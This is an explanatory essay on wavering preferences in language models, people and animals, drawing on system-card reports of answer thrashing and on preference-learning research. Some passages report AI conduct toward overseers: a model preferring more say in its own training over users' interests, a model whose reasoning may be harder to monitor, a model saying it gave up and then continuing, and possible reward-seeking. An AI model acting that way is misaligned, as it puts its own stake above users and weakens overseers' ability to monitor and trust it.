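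Adding a "none of the above" option helps only if models choose it when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), no model chose it when a problem had a solution. When a problem had none, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3 per cent. The paper also compared free-text and multiple-choice versions of questions about preferences that had no determinate answer, and the format made a significant difference in 39 of 79 comparisons. This shows that a multiple-choice format can influence a model's answer when the question doesn't determine one. However, these tests concern how models reason about preferences, which may differ from how they make their own choices.

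How much harm a forced answer does depends on how the undecided agent picks one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines this for a learner that tries to infer how much weight an individual gives to different considerations. Forced answers bias the estimated weights unless the individual tosses a coin when undecided. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues assumes coin tosses, so it covers only the harmless case.

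Wang and colleagues give the best partial answer to the criticism, because they also observed what the models did outside the forced choices between two options. They asked each model to write 20 essays on any topic, and another model labelled 84 per cent of the essays "contemplative". They then wrote questions that would lead to such essays and mixed them with the Quora questions. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to all the other types. For this preference, at least, the forced choices agree with what the models do freely. The result is weaker evidence about their choices between professional tasks.

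A model that picks each of two jobs half of the time might be indifferent between them, have a preferential gap, or always choose the first job listed. Swapping the order shows whether the model always chooses the first job. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, a researcher could slightly improve one of the jobs. An indifferent model should then consistently pick the improved job, but a model with a preferential gap should still sometimes pick the other.

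### Which models the tests cover

| Study | Models | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23, including GPT-4o | "A" or "B" only |
| Wang and colleagues | 20, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | "A" or "B", then the task; 11 models could reason first |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | One token, without reasoning |
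| Chawla and colleagues | 7 open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | The label of one option; some models reasoned first |

The developers of the strongest models in this table have since announced more capable ones, so these four studies do not cover the current frontier. The evidence for several orderings comes only from fairly small models and may not apply to much larger ones. But the test needs only repeated answers, so researchers could run it on proprietary models too. Cost need not be a serious obstacle, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 running all 20 of their models.

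## Models that waver while they reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for changes of mind within a single answer as well as between separate ones. One case occurred during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. The model had to find the area S of a triangle and reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It then wrote that the area was 48. It noticed the mistake, confirmed that the answer was 24, and wrote 48 again. After several more rounds, it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer derived 24 correctly, then gave the area as 48.

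This oscillation between two candidate answers is called *answer thrashing*, a name from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

### Where the 48 came from

In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem and earns more reward if its answer matches a stored label. The label for the triangle was 48, which was wrong. Attempts that ended in 48 therefore earned more than attempts that ended in 24, and training made 48 a more likely response to this problem. The model could also do the algebra, so it had two learned responses that disagreed.

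Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels. To investigate the triangle problem further, the researchers used an *attribution graph*, a map of the internal features that contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers associate with a particular concept or response. They traced the written 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They also applied an *activation oracle*, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words, to one token of the problem. Its descriptions included a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

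The timing supports Anthropic's explanation. If the 48 had come from a slip in the algebra, nothing should have favoured it before the algebra began. But the graph and the oracle both concern a single transcript, and an oracle can produce a plausible but false description. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model stopped writing 48. Researchers could also deliberately mislabel some problems and check whether thrashing appeared only on those.

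The model may alternate between answers because each response is stronger at a different point in the text. Where an answer belongs, the memorised 48 is stronger. Once 48 appears next to a calculation that gives 24, a correction becomes the likely continuation. Miller's rats hovered partway down the alley for a similar reason, since their position determined which tendency was stronger. A running total of the evidence, as in decision field theory, is a less plausible explanation because it would soon have settled on 24, which the calculation favours every time.

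### How often it happens

Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and did not expect it to be common outside training. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than for Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of about one transcript in 3,000 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the answer it had been trying to give, but it occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list.

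In later cases, Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over the name of a variable in a program, where no wrong label was involved. Because of these cases, Anthropic now thinks that memorising any sequence can cause thrashing, even if the sequence isn't an answer.

The reports on more recent models use a broader measure, the share of training transcripts in which a model commits to an answer and then reverses itself at least ten times.

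| Model | What Anthropic counted | How often in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About 0.03% (implied) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | About 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten or more reversals | Above 10% early on, lower by the end |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ten or more reversals | Never above 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten or more reversals | Lowest of the models measured |

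A model can reverse itself without having memorised anything, so the jump from 0.01 to 10 per cent does not mean that thrashing became a thousand times as common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a transcript in which the model had to decide which names some code should recognise for a local computer. It repeatedly declared its choice final and then reopened the question. Anthropic had also reported such excessive uncertainty in Opus 4.7.

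A transcript in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows balanced considerations more clearly. The model had found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It wrote that the reading behind 2/5 used more of the problem's setup, while the one behind 1/3 made the problem better posed. It put the odds at about even and switched between them 30 times before committing to one.

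The accumulation models describe this case much better than they describe thrashing. The drift is close to zero, so the longer the model deliberates, the smaller the lead it should require before choosing, as with the woman comparing two similar flats.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that transcripts with many reversals were three to five times as likely as others to express distress. Anthropic attributes only about 1 per cent of the distress to tasks that, like the triangle problem, were broken or impossible. The rest arose on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify.

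### Changing course too early

A model can also waver between methods. *Underthinking* means abandoning a promising line of reasoning before it produces a result. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) identified it in models that, like OpenAI's o1, reason at length before answering. These models often mark a change of approach with a word such as "alternatively", which makes the changes easy to count. One answer from QwQ-32B-Preview contained 25 separate lines of thought. All the models in the study switched more often on harder problems, but this did not necessarily make them more accurate.

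According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which summarises this work, wrong answers contained 225 per cent more tokens than correct ones and 418 per cent more switches between lines of thought, so each line of thought was roughly a third shorter. An answer can therefore be too long overall because the model pursued each idea too briefly.

These figures do not prove that switching causes mistakes, because hard problems could cause both, just as they can make people both slow and wrong. In a set of 500 mathematics problems, *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that underthinking was more common on harder problems, and more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. To tell which explanation is right, researchers can compare several answers to the same problem, or change how often a model switches and see whether its accuracy changes.

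But switching less often is not always better. Suppose one line of thought in four yields the answer after five steps, and the others never do. After each step without an answer, the model switches to a new line with a fixed probability.

| Chance of switching after each step | Average steps to reach the answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 127 |
| 20% | 45 |
| 10% | 52 |
| 5% | 79 |
| 2% | 168 |

If the model has a 50 per cent chance of abandoning its current line after each step, it nearly always leaves a promising one before the fifth step. If the chance is 2 per cent, it takes an average of 50 steps to leave each dead end. It would need only 11 steps if it could recognise promising lines well enough to stay with all of them and had a 50 per cent chance of leaving any other line after each step.

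Some remedies simply suppress switching, for example by making words such as "alternatively" less likely. They can reduce switching in a restless model from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, but they also keep it in dead ends. *SmartSwitch* instead promotes deeper exploration of individual thoughts. *SteadyThought* (2026) criticises indiscriminate suppression and proposes training a model at the points where it might switch, so that it persists with promising thoughts but can still leave poor ones. Rohlfshagen and Bryson's flexible latch similarly let simulated animals persist but still reconsider.

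### Reasoning for too long

A model can also lose accuracy by reasoning for too long, even if it switches at sensible moments. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes work by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell. They attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step. Accuracy peaked at a shorter length for more capable models.

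A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each step has a 20 per cent chance of completing the solution, if it is not yet complete, and a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects. For a more capable model, let the chance of completing the solution be 50 per cent per step. If the model always uses a fixed number of steps, its accuracy is as follows:

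| Steps | Weaker model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 88% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% |
| 20 | 66% | 67% |
| 40 | 45% | 45% |

The weaker model does best at about ten steps and the more capable one at about five. After 40 steps, both have almost certainly found the solution at some point, but have probably spoiled it since.

*The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the errors to the model's limited capacity for attention, not to the difficulty of the individual steps. It proposes handing the work to an external tool when the reasoning would become too long. But tools do not stop a model from persisting too long. When a tool returned no output, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get an answer from it before apologising to the user. Marjanović and colleagues, whom *The Deterministic Horizon* also cites, found a milder form of the same fault in DeepSeek-R1, which kept returning to ways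 of framing a problem that it had already explored.

### What written reasoning can show

The triangle transcript is good evidence that the model could work out the right answer and kept writing the wrong one, but poor evidence of why. The model wrote that it was typing 48 by accident, and later that its fingers were possessed. A reader with only the text might have suspected a random fault, but the internal analysis pointed to a memorised answer. A model's statements about what it will do next are not reliable either. While trying to prove an inequality that could not be proved, Mythos Preview wrote that it was giving up and then continued.

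A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that affects its internal state. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, Anthropic weakened the internal representations associated with being tested. The model then almost stopped writing that it might be in a test, but the activation oracle still found signs of this awareness in many transcripts. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested awareness. This generous criterion probably produced some false positives. Still, the result is a reason not to treat steady prose as proof that the model isn't alternating between motives internally.

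Training can widen this gap. If a developer penalised a model for writing "wait, no", the words might disappear while the uncertainty remained. Anthropic says that it did not penalise such expressions in Opus 4.8, and concludes that the model reversed itself less as training went on because it had become less uncertain. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because rewards for other things can also change how a model writes. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

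Internal measurements can partly check the text, but neither of the two described here can identify thrashing by itself. In Mythos Preview, activity associated with stubbornness and outrage, averaged over 40 cases of thrashing, rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. Anthropic cautions that these measures also respond to wording, so some agreement with an angry text is expected. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

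Researchers can measure how often a model reverses itself by counting the reversals in its written reasoning. To find out what causes them, they have to intervene inside the model or change its training.

### Two answers or two goals

When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one copy of the model described it as knowing what is right and being unable to act on it. This is more like someone who keeps writing last year's date in January, when habit interferes with her one goal of writing the correct date, than like Ovid's Medea, who sees the better course and follows the worse. Medea has a desire that the worse course would satisfy, but nothing in the triangle transcript suggests that the model wants the answer to be 48, and it treats 48 as a mistake throughout its reasoning.

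Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about how its answers would be graded, so it could have chosen 48 to earn reward. But then its reasoning would probably contain some argument for 48, such as that the grader expected it. The absence of such an argument is only moderate evidence against this explanation, given the limits of written reasoning. The variable names are better evidence, since failing to write the name that the rest of the program needs would earn no obvious reward.

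In the probability problem, the model had two readings of one question and was trying to find the intended answer, so this is not a conflict between goals either. The code example is closer to one, because a short list of names and a more inclusive list have different advantages, but both would serve the aim of writing good code.

In another test, which did involve conflicting goals, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between changes it had suggested to its own situation, such as more say in its training, and outcomes that were better for users. It chose the changes 83 per cent of the time when the alternative was to save a user several hours of work, but only 12 per cent of the time when the alternative was to refuse a request that would cause someone minor harm. These figures concern separate choices, and a model could waver at length before each one. But they show that a model from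 the same family as those that cannot stop writing 48 can still have a fairly clear order of priority between goals.

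## Inferring motives from inconsistent choices

Anthropic could look inside the model that kept writing 48, but an observer of a person or an animal usually has only a record of choices, and very different causes can produce the same record. Suppose an assistant program books the woman's mornings at the pool. Last month she swam on 60 per cent of mornings and had a coffee instead on the others.

| Possible cause | What happens on the coffee mornings | What the program should do |
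|---|---|---|
| Noise | She slightly prefers the swim, but chooses unreliably | Book the swim every day |
| A changed need | She has skipped breakfast and is hungry | Ask whether she has eaten |
| Several orderings | She ranks the options differently from the day before | Ask her each morning |
| A planning error | She meant to swim, but her route took her past the café | Suggest the gate on the other side |

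A program can predict that she will swim 60 per cent of the time next month without identifying the cause, but it has to identify the cause to help her, because each cause calls for different help.

### Working backwards from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The researcher works out which rewards would have made the agent's actions likely.

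This requires an assumption about how the agent turns its goals into actions. The usual one is that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(α × expected utility of the action),

where α measures how reliably it picks the best action. At α = 0 it acts at random.

Suppose the program starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses, that the swim is worth 1 more to the woman than the coffee and that it is worth 1 less. With α = 1, she should swim 73 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 27 per cent under the second. Six swims and four coffees are about 7.4 times as likely under the first, so the program then assigns a probability of 88 per cent to her preferring the swim. If she had chosen the coffee six times, it would assign the same probability to her preferring the coffee, even if she had set out to swim on all ten mornings. More data in the same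 proportions would raise that probability, because the program treats every departure from her usual choice as noise. Most of these methods also assume that preferences stay fixed, so they would treat the effect of her hunger as noise too.

### Allowing for false beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that treats inconsistent choices as noise may predict this person's behavior well but be wrong about what he values. They therefore consider a wider range of explanations, each specifying what the agent wants, what it believes, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it is naive or sophisticated about its later choices.

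Their agents walk around a small map to find lunch. Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but the path passes a donut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Suppose that a donut is worth 6 to her when she arrives and −4 one step later, when she feels ill, while lunch at the café is worth 2 and then 6. If she divides each value by 1 plus the delay in steps, her options look like this:

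| | Nearer donut shop | Farther donut shop | Café by the short path | Café by a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Value at the start | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Value at the door of the farther shop | – | 4.00 | 2.17 | – |

Alice is naive, so she heads for the café and gives in at the donut shop on the way. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would never get past the donut shop, so she takes the longer path.

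Alice's walk is hard to explain without a planning error. She would have gone to the nearer branch if she simply preferred donuts, and kept walking if she simply preferred the café. By the method of Evans and colleagues, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, but not by enough to have resisted the donut. Beth's walk has another good explanation if a noodle shop on her route was closed, because she may have set out for it without knowing that.

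Evans and colleagues then tested the method on three of one agent's lunches. The agent had donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer path. The method estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café, while a version that allowed for noise but not for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The researchers also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error for a sample of 50 is about 14 percentage points, twice what the paper reports, so the result is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices.

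Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people's guesses are also an imperfect standard, since the method could match those guesses and still be wrong about the agent. False beliefs can mislead a program in other settings too. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) consider people who give a robot feedback but misunderstand how its surroundings work. A program that ignores the misunderstanding can misjudge what they want.

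### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which mistakes an agent could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that nobody can avoid decisions of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy,

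π = p(R),

which gives her action in every situation. To make the task as easy as possible, they let the observer know the whole policy.

Even then, any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. All of the following explanations fit Alice:

- She wants to eat at the café, and she is naive about temptation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each step, and she plans perfectly.
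- She wants nothing, and would walk the same way whatever she wanted.
- She hates every step she takes, and always does what she hates most.

The competing explanations of Alice's choices predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. A program that tries to help her can't guarantee a good result either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour will place its result short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

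Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the last three, even though they seem perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce Alice's policy with one short extra step, which applies the planner to the reward. Another short step turns the policy into the explanation "she wants to do exactly what she does". If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the extra steps take 200, this perverse explanation takes at most 1,000,200. Turning an explanation into its opposite is even easier, since it only requires a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

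This argument has a gap, because 200 bits may not be negligible. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, which makes an explanation that is ten bits shorter about a thousand times as likely. So the proofs don't rule out that the true explanation is the simplest by a small margin. However, such small differences depend on the choice of programming language, which isn't evidence about whether Alice likes the café.

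Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the shortest, because it must state how strong each of Alice's biases is. They argue that her behaviour doesn't determine this, since people disagree about which behaviour is rational and sometimes change their minds. The conjecture is plausible, but they have not proved it, and the claim that simplicity positively favours the wrong explanations depends on it.

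*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares the problem with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if both make identical predictions. Which explanation is used does matter for preferences, because a program designed to help Alice would take her to the café on one explanation and keep her away from it on another.

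### Which assumptions help

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. A researcher can give a program some of these assumptions. For example, if people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, then a person does not hate every step they take, but if people also make mistakes, that person may not want everything they do.

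These two assumptions still leave many explanations, which Evans and colleagues narrow down by listing the possible mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more flexible method that first assumes the agent is rational apart from noise, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors. A detailed list gives more definite answers, but if the agent's real mistake isn't on it, those answers may be wrong and still appear certain.

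Asking Alice what she wants is sensible, but her answer is also part of her behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

### What decision times add

Decision times also need an assumption, in this case a theory of how people decide, but researchers can test the theory separately. In the drift diffusion model with noise of 1, the following two agents choose A equally often:

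| | Drift | Threshold | Chooses A | Mean time | Chooses A if made to decide after 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.41 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 | 79% |
| Second agent | 0.10 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 | 58% |

The first agent has a clear preference and decides hastily, while the second is careful but nearly indifferent. Someone who only counts their choices cannot tell the two apart, and so would not expect them to differ when both have to think for 4 units.

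Each agent's drift can be calculated from its choices and response times. If each choice of A scores 1 and each choice of B scores −1, both agents average 0.2. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the fact that the average choice divided by the average time equals the drift divided by the threshold. This is about 0.8 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The choice percentages give the drift multiplied by the threshold, which is about 0.2 for both. Multiplying these two values and taking the square root gives a drift of 0.4 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second.

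Researchers who ignore decision times may therefore mistake caution for desire. Many learning models include a "reward sensitivity", which measures how strongly expected rewards influence choices. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) shows that this sensitivity is proportional to the person's caution. If one group of patients seems less sensitive to reward than another, they may only be less cautious, with a lower threshold for deciding.

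The recorded time also includes reading the question and pressing a button. If these take half a unit and the researcher overlooks them, the first agent's drift appears to be 0.23 instead of 0.41. The second agent's estimated drift barely changes, because half a unit is a small part of 3.9 units.

### Learning preferences from response times

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and the strength is hardest to infer from choices when the preference is strong. With a threshold of 1, a person with a drift of 3 chooses the favoured answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and one with a drift of 4 does so 99.97 per cent of the time. A researcher would need more than a thousand choices to notice the difference. But their mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25, and a few dozen decisions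 could be enough to tell these apart.

Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of an option's features. As the rewards get larger, the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. They extend the approach of *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), in which the learning program picks its own questions, to data that someone else has collected. Their method was clearly more accurate in tests, including one with pairs of computer-generated images. However, they simulated all the choices and response times with the same kind of model their method assumes, so these tests could not show how well it works on real people.

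Response times can also help when many people answer a question differently. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A with a drift of 1, and 40 per cent prefer answer B with a drift of 2. With a threshold of 1, 54 per cent of all choices are for A, although the average drift is 0.2 towards B. The choices alone don't reveal this, but response times can help, because the people who prefer B take 0.48 units of time on average and the others take 0.76.

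In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average drift by giving quick answers more weight. This works even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. With a threshold of 1, an answer after half a unit of time gets a weight of about 1.0, and one after a whole unit gets about 0.16. An earlier method, in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), gives estimates that improve quickly with more data if the researcher knows the threshold. The newer method estimates the threshold from the response times.

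Echenique and colleagues tested this on 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward immediately and a larger one later. They compared the estimated balance between money and delay with the average of the estimates for each person. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their method reached about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.994, which left little room for improvement. Their method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If the two agents in the table above were in the sample, it would misclassify some of the second agent's caution as a weak preference.

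Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this problem by comparing each person's response times only with that person's other times. They assume that a person's quicker choices reflect stronger preferences, but not that the times follow a particular formula. With simulated times, their method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match learning from choices alone. The method did not help with real times from 227 people who had compared written answers. They suggest that the times were less informative because participants also had to rate and justify their choices. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

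The theoretical case for recording response times is therefore strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that the kind of program it studies cannot adapt to every new person from choices alone, but can if it also has their response times. There is much less evidence from real people. Recording response times takes almost no effort, so the best next step would be to collect them from people who only make choices.

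### Telling the four causes apart

The assistant program at the pool could run a few simple tests to find out why the woman's choices vary. The tests also rely on assumptions that most people would accept, such as that breakfast changes her hunger but not her taste for swimming.

An observer trying to infer a person's motives should first repeat the choice over many mornings, and ask about more than one pair of options each morning. Suppose she chooses a swim over coffee 60 per cent of the time, and a swim over going home 60 per cent of the time. If noise affects each choice independently, she will choose the swim in both pairs on 36 per cent of mornings. If she instead ranks the swim first on 60 per cent of mornings and last on the rest, she will choose it in both pairs on 60 per cent of mornings. The totals for each pair are the same in both cases, but the observer can distinguish them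 by how often she chooses the swim in both pairs on the same morning.

A changing need can produce the same combinations as a changing ranking, since hunger may put the coffee first all morning. To tell the two apart, the program can vary the need by offering her breakfast on randomly chosen days. If she swims almost every time on those days, hunger was the cause. She should be doing the same thing before each choice, because people and animals with a persistence margin tend to continue whatever they have started.

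Varying the time limit helps if her ranking changes so quickly that two choices on one morning can differ. Suppose she has to decide after a fixed time and chooses the swim in 60 per cent of cases. If the variation is noise that averages out as she thinks, giving her four times as long should raise the figure to about 69 per cent. If she picks a ranking at random at the start of each choice and keeps to it, the figure should stay at 60 per cent. If extra time makes her favour the coffee, her attention has probably moved to a different motive.

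These checks may not rule out a planning error, so the program also needs to measure her preference differently. It can ask her the evening before, when she is as hungry as she will be in the morning. If she chooses the swim every evening but has the coffee whenever her route passes the café, noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would not depend on the route. The program can then suggest the other gate for a few weeks. If she swims on those mornings and is still glad at lunchtime that she did, the program has good reason to think the coffee was a temptation. If she starts walking round to the café anyway, it should probably stop booking the swim.
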